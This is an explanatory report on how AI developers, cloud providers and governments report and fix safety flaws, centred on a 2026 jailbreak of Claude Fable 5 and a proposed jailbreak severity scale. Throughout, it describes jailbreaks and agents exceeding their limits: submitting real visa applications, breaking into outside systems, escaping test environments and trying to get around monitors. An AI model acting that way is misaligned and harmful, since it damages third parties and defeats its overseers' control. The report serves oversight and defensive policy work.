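# Reporting and fixing safety flaws in frontier AI: how developers, cloud providers and governments notify each other, and what remediation agreements contain

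## What gets reported, by whom and to whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. Their developers sell access directly and through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host the models and resell access to them. Customers increasingly run the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. When a model has a safety flaw or does damage, the people who know about it, those who can fix it and those it endangers often work for different organisations. Incident reporting and remediation are how those organisations tell each other what happened and agree on what to repair.

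In a June 2026 case, the people who found a flaw, those who could fix it and those it could harm were three separate groups. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an attack on one of them. Amazon could not fix the flaw because only Anthropic controls the model and its filters. If a criminal had found the same technique, the owners of the vulnerable software, who neither built nor sold the model, would have borne the losses. Anthropic holds that the risk was small, since every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Amazon still reported its finding to the US government, and the export controls that followed led Anthropic to suspend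 the model for all users for more than two weeks.

### Flaws, jailbreaks, incidents and near misses

A safety flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, an agent has a safety flaw if it ignores a stop command when its task is nearly done. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reporting systems, uses "flaw" to cover both what safety engineers call hazards and what security engineers call vulnerabilities.

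A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, like the one Amazon's researchers found. Most are narrow and unlock a single behaviour. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding relatively minor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was more concerned about Fable 5 in general. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the head of its red team (staff who attack a model in order to test it) as reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak on the day of release. Anthropic wrote three weeks later that nobody had found one. Both statements can be true, but there is some tension between them.

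An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm or unauthorised action, whereas flaws and jailbreaks are properties of a system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. If a network filter had stopped the model from reaching the live site, the episode would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

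These boundaries are not settled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines "incident" by effects, covering both events that caused real-world harm and events that could have, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Three US agencies have since chosen a different test: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.) The visa applications look like an incident under the agencies' test. Under the effects test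 they are arguably only a near miss, since no harm came of them. They almost certainly count as neither under California's law, because loss of control of a model qualifies there only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

The federal definition also excludes jailbreaks, because the agencies regard an agent that an outsider tricks into misbehaving as following instructions, even though they came from the wrong person. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. Developers had asked for something of this kind. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings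 March 2026* (2026), a summary of filings to NIST, records that Anthropic and Microsoft both thought the existing federal definitions were a poor fit for cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

The main dispute over how much of this companies should have to report by law concerns near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, argues for leaving them to voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses while trialling safe harbours, which are rules that shield those who report in good faith from some penalties. The Forum's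 members would have to do the reporting, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat, but the concern about the volume of reports is valid regardless of who raises it.

### Why a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary software bug, find the faulty lines of code and ship a patch, which fixes the problem for everyone who installs it. Flaws in a language model are harder to reproduce because the model samples its text from probabilities, so the same prompt may be refused on one try and succeed on the next. They also can't be traced to particular lines of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set in training. Developers can retrain the model, but this takes time and can disturb behaviour that was fine before.

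The fix is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks any that it flags as dangerous. Anthropic trained a new one in response to Amazon's report, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real risk is probably well below that, because Anthropic reports that what gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need, and it also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Even so, a claim that a flaw is fixed needs to include the block rate and the test used to measure it.

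The repair's new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which go to an older model instead. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably benign. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and deliberately widened it for this model. Developers can nearly always reduce jailbreaks by blocking more harmless requests and inconveniencing more customers, but Anthropic thinks making a model completely jailbreak-proof is "probably impossible". The company concedes that all software has vulnerabilities, but those are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

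Engineers who receive a report need to know the model's version, its mode and how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product), but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name. The same technique may also work against several developers' models, so a repair at one company can leave the others exposed.

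### The parties

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights, training and safeguards; logs of use on its own service | Retrain, add a classifier, suspend access, warn others |
| Cloud provider | Accounts and activity on its own platform, as far as its contracts allow; results of its own tests | Cut off a customer or stop selling the model, but not alter it |
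| Outside tester | The model's answers, and whatever further access the developer grants | Report or publish |
| Affected organisation | Traces in its own systems | Close the hole, call the police, sue |
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Models that developers submit for testing | Evaluate and advise |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports and risk summaries filed under state law | Collect them and pass them on |
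| AI Office (European Commission) | Incident reports and documents it requests | Investigate; the Commission can fine |
| National AI security institutes | Models that developers let them test | Test, advise, publish |

One company can appear in several rows. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, tests them and builds its own. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) points out. Outsiders would find it hard to tell why Amazon reported a flaw or kept quiet about one.

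Reporting is hardest for outside testers. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but recipients do not share reports by default, so a researcher whose finding affects five developers has to file five reports on five different forms. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports.

An affected organisation may not know that an AI system was involved. Hoefer writes that Philadelphia's police received a false tip in July 2026 and learned only in early October that an Anthropic model had sent it. Anthropic itself had noticed in late September.

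The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI, is the industry's main point of contact in Washington. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It therefore sees roughly what developers choose to show it. Other parts of the Commerce Department have stronger powers, including export controls. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and, under the statute's text as CounselStack reproduces it, from any member of the public. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state can forward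 incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government.

When an incident involves several of these parties, who is responsible for what remains unsettled. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

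### Four grounds for passing on information

Contracts are the oldest source of reporting duties. A hosting agreement, a testing agreement or the terms of a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) can require one side to notify the other, or to stay silent. Only the signatories can enforce such a clause, by terminating the deal or going to court. If an AI agent breaks into someone's system, the system's owner usually has no contract with the agent's developer, and so no contractual right to be told.

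AI reporting laws bind companies whether or not they agree, but they apply to few companies and cover little. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to report, and California's deadlines are days or hours. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and the European Commission can impose fines. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment, and no breakout so far that has clearly met the threshold for reporting under state law. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and California officials said that the event fell short of mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although lawyers can still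 dispute whether the Act required a report. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, made publicly or to its peers, to share information. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic pledged to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly about significant jailbreaks and to submit its new safeguards for independent testing. No authority can enforce the promise itself, so the company's incentives to keep it are its reputation and the prospect of legislation. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025 is more formal. It allows Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities,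 which recipients may use only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements at member firms but names none. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation unclear.

Companies also report flaws informally, by phone. Amazon's staff called administration officials on a Thursday night to share their report on Fable 5, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his own calls that the bypass was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic as saying that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Informal contact is voluntary, and nobody can demand a record of it. In this case it still led to a more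 drastic government response than any statutory report had by then. Calling is fast, which helps when a flaw is dangerous, but whoever calls first frames the problem before anyone has agreed how serious it is.

### From pledges to laws, 2023 to 2025

The first arrangements were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would, among other things, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws. Four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. In November the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes to test models. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform it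 (NIST, 2025).

California made the first serious attempt to require reporting. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which, according to LegiPlex's summary, would have required developers to report each AI safety incident affecting a covered model and give state lawyers access to unredacted audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts for advice. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, kept incident reporting but focused it on disasters. According to the California Assembly analysis, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and New York's governor signed a reporting law, the RAISE Act, that December. Legislators wrote all three laws before AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' systems in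 significant numbers, which partly explains why the laws fit the incidents of 2026 badly.

### The order of the work

Whoever receives a report of a flaw or incident has to confirm it and judge its severity, a step known as triage. The developer or cloud provider then decides which other companies need to know. Its lawyers check whether a legal deadline has started to run, and its executives decide what to tell the federal government when no statute requires them to report. Organisations that the model has harmed need their own notice. Investigators secure the logs and look for the cause. The last step is the remedy, which specifies what the company will change, by when, and who will check. These steps overlap in practice, and a company can do harm by finishing one before starting the next. For example, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached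 a Medicare statistics portal, and later apologised for holding back its preliminary findings until its internal investigation was complete.

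## Receiving a report and judging how serious the flaw is

### Where reports come from

Most warnings about a model probably come from the developer's own monitoring. Staff can't read every conversation with a popular model, so software has to pick out the ones a person should review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's latest method. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a human should look. On Fable 5 this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.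 These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both systems missed.

Some incidents surface only when staff go back through old logs. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in three cases a Claude model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. This is a good argument for publishing incidents early, since disclosure can prompt competitors to check their own logs.

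Government testers supply some of the most serious reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such testing can also cause incidents. On 4 August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards. Cloud providers and rival developers also report what they find, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

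Independent researchers depend on whatever reporting channel the developer offers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but has far fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also warn other developers, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

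Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which give users no space to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so he has a stake in how they treat testers, but much of the case rests on the companies' own published rules.

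### What a usable report contains

CNAS notes that during the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic described the evidence for the jailbreak as merely "verbal". Engineers can do little with a verbal account, because they need to reproduce a flaw before they can grade or fix it. Software security has long handled reports through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it some time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI that would also cover flaws other than security vulnerabilities.

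Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with some fields filled in automatically and others optional. For flaws in a model's output, it recommends that reporters state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. A jailbreak that works in 180 of 200 attempts is a different problem from one that works in three, and the recipient can't tell them apart from a single screenshot.

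AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, sorts reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue" is based on one or a few samples, and an "advisory" is based on several incidents. A "measurement" is supported by data and a metric, and it becomes a "detection" if the result crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. A single screenshot may be the first sign of a serious flaw, so a developer shouldn't ignore an "issue", but its engineers will have to measure the flaw themselves.

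Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, to collect this information once and send it to everyone concerned. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release on 1 July, when it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The tool can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

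### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitors. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts and combines real-world events with tests, in some of which engineers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm.

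Even a rare behaviour can occur many times when developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. In an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete its task without escaping the test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, although most tests are less likely to provoke them.

Reviewers still have to work out which episodes matter. If each took half an hour to review, 20,000 episodes would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

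### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Amazon reported its finding, the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, and no common standard for which findings developers should fix first or when governments should step in. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos for cyber defence. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

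| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no further than tools already available | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or types of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
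| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

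Grading starts with capability gain. If attackers could get the same help from scanners, public attack tools or other AI models, the score is zero, grading stops, and the finding is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Unreliable output also lowers the score, because an attacker who has to pick out the few results that work is still supplying the expertise.

If there is some capability gain, the grader scores the other three axes. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a skilled hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A technique that takes days of clever prompting but produces expert-level attacks would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

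The grader then adds the four scores, and the total gives a level of low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Addition suits such a scale if each point stands for a multiple, such as three times as many targets, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. This reading would also explain the early stop, because a capability gain of zero makes the whole product zero.

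The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if they think the formula understates the danger. They might do so because a single output is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. They might also do so because the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or because an attacker could combine it with other unfixed flaws. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the published examples at either end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

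One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many programs use to keep logs. Attackers could run their own code on a computer by getting it to log a specially written message. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this vulnerability. It assumes that no other tool or model could have done this in December 2021, so the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Today the same finding would give no capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

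### How the scale compares with CVSS

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, as the kind of standard that AI lacks. Log4Shell scored 10.0 on CVSS in December 2021, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021). Rapid7, a security company, still listed it at 10 in June 2026, more than four years after the fix came out. The score hasn't changed because the base score covers only traits that are "constant over time and across user environments", according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification. This is reasonable because Log4Shell remains as dangerous as ever to a company that hasn't installed the fix. But a model that can find Log4Shell no longer gives attackers anything new, so it is also reasonable to rate that ability very differently.

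CVSS also has a second stage that Anthropic's draft lacks. After the vendor publishes a base score for a reasonable worst case, customers adjust it for their own circumstances, as the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* sets out. A similar stage would be useful for AI. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a jailbreak matters far more in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. But Resilient Cyber doubts that customers would adjust the scores, because most never did with CVSS.

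Security teams have also learned not to set priorities by severity alone. A CVSS base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber notes that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that accounts for more of this context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability within 30 days. Anthropic's axes for discoverability and ease of weaponisation capture some of the same information, but none of its four axes records whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, which may be the most urgent thing to know.

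### Weaknesses and rival scales

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would have no level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but want equivalents for other catastrophic risks. The scale also can't grade damage that a model does on its own. The visa applications, the Hugging Face break-in and many of the episodes Mills describes involved no jailbreak, so there was no technique for an attacker to discover or weaponise. A company could adopt the scale in full and still have no way to sort most of its backlog.

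The moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to fix one jailbreak, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects few people. It works less well as a measure of danger. Suppose five developers release models that leak the same new capability. Each could score its own leak at zero by pointing to the other four, even though attackers can now do something they couldn't a year earlier.

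Scoring a flaw's discoverability can reward researchers for publishing it. A jailbreak scores zero if the researcher keeps it secret and the maximum if they post it online. These scores correctly describe the immediate risk, but if developers allocate money or attention by score, careful researchers will get less of both. A score can also become outdated as soon as someone else publishes the technique.

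Developers grade their own flaws, and they have reasons to rate them as less serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, and that a written record of a known danger could help plaintiffs prove negligence. The rule against lowering a level is weak protection because it applies only after someone has scored the axes. A developer that wants a low grade can score capability gain as zero, and the axes are then never added up. Amazon's finding, which Anthropic says weaker models could match, would score at or near CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, and the scale's first step settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour. That step may still be right, but this is a reason to want someone other than the developer to do the grading.

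CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and grade it on four axes. Universality and diffusion roughly match breadth and discoverability in Anthropic's draft, and "unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is. The fourth axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent, and depth would probably be a useful addition because so much misuse now involves agents.

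Other proposals cover more than jailbreaks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers data poisoning and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's author, who discloses that he is a founding member, considers it the natural place for a common standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those levels would apply to whole models, as biosafety levels apply to laboratories, so an engineer could not use them to decide which of two flaws to fix first.

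The industry has since moved towards a common scale for jailbreaks. In November, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The Forum's backing makes rival developers more likely to use the same terms, but its members are the companies whose models need grading.

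### Decisions at triage

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The promise sets no deadline for confirmation. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock, so someone should read an urgent report quickly, but engineers still need time to reproduce the flaw. In June the government imposed export controls before there was an agreed severity grade, and CNAS writes that the severity was still in dispute two weeks later.

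CNAS recommends stronger responses to flaws graded as more severe. The mildest response is to patch the specific jailbreak. Stronger ones are to rework the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, and end public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the developer's fix failed.

Anthropic's draft includes no way for an outsider to contest a grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert, who would apply published criteria. The company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would count the overrides, so that a habit of grading too low would become visible. Grading by the government, as CNAS proposes, would remove the commercial incentive to grade too low. But officials would probably grade too high, because the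 public would blame them for an attack they had failed to prevent and hardly at all for coding requests that a filter blocked unnecessarily. An independent expert with no stake in the model or the politics seems the better choice, provided that the expert can decide within hours when necessary.

If a developer grades a flaw too high, engineers waste time, more harmless requests are blocked and, in the extreme case, all users lose access to the model. Grading it too low leaves attackers free to use the flaw, and other developers may never hear about it. Underrating a serious flaw is usually worse. If ignoring a serious flaw would do 20 times as much damage as an unnecessary fix, the fix is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flaw is serious exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Developers may judge this differently, because they lose the annoyed customers while other people suffer most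 of the attacks. They can reduce both risks by acting before the grade is final. Anthropic, for instance, can widen or narrow its safety margin, so it could block a suspect type of request for a few days while its engineers reproduce the flaw, then relax the filter if the problem proves minor.

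## How cloud providers and other companies pass on what they find

### How a cloud provider sells another company's model

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic delivers a copy of the model, and AWS runs it in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS bills the customer, but AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes the model as a third-party product. The seller's own licence terms may apply in addition to AWS's, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Google likewise hosts and manages Claude on its Vertex AI platform, under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

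Until June 2026, this arrangement kept developers from seeing what cloud customers did with their models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that prompts and answers for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS, so Anthropic's logs held no record of anyone misusing Claude there.

Customers who wanted to use Fable 5 on Bedrock had to accept a new condition that let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff read them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it needed the data to study and block jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy had "real costs" with customers. One critic complained in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had stopped being a neutral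 broker.

AWS has since stopped sending the data, and its *Data retention* now calls the sharing option a legacy setting with no effect. AWS keeps the prompts and answers, and its own staff review them because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. The rules differ by model and customer.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection | Who or what reviews it | Does the developer receive it? |
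|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Software | No |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | All traffic, for 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 now | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Software, then AWS staff if flagged | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for customers in a special programme until the end of 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No |

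Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a programme for customers who can't let outsiders hold their data. These customers will later keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and software will check those records for misuse. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic did, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

### Who can cut off access, and who has to be told

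AWS looks for breaches of the developer's usage policy as well as its own. If it finds a possible breach, it can email the customer for an explanation or suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic can decide to withdraw a model from sale, but it has to ask AWS to do so.

The published terms contain much less about notice. AWS's abuse-detection rules provide for reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when the system detects apparent child sexual abuse material. They have no such provision for telling Anthropic that a customer has found a jailbreak. Anthropic's own terms reserve the right to keep and review data from its most capable models, including data from cloud platforms. The two sets of terms are consistent, because Anthropic's allow something that AWS doesn't currently do,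 but a customer who read only one company's documents could easily misunderstand the arrangement. The wording also changes over time. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to service terms, recorded in September that AWS had removed a reference to the data processing agreement covering transfers to Anthropic.

The hosting contracts between the companies are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they require each side to report jailbreaks to the other within hours or don't mention jailbreaks at all. These terms matter more now that AWS reviews Fable's traffic itself, because Anthropic depends on AWS to pass on anything it finds. An attacker who splits a task between Bedrock, Google's platform and Anthropic's own service would leave each company with only part of the evidence.

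### Sharing between competitors

Amazon and Anthropic could already exchange such findings under the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which both had signed. But press accounts of the June case describe phone calls between executives and officials, and mention no notice through the Forum. The agreement also leaves out many developers. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do them. Members can warn OpenAI through the agreement, but Moonshot isn't a party to it.

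Project Glasswing mainly deals with flaws that Claude finds in other software. It began in April with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, and then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The members know Mythos well, so they are in a good position to report flaws in Claude itself.

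Glasswing's growth also damaged relations with the government. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan relay, the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the report is right, Amazon's warning reached people who were already worried about Mythos.

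### From the release to the shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for public use, and only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards before launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

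SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the British institute's red team made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that produced harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on multi-step tasks that used software tools. Nothing public shows that this finding influenced the US government's decision.

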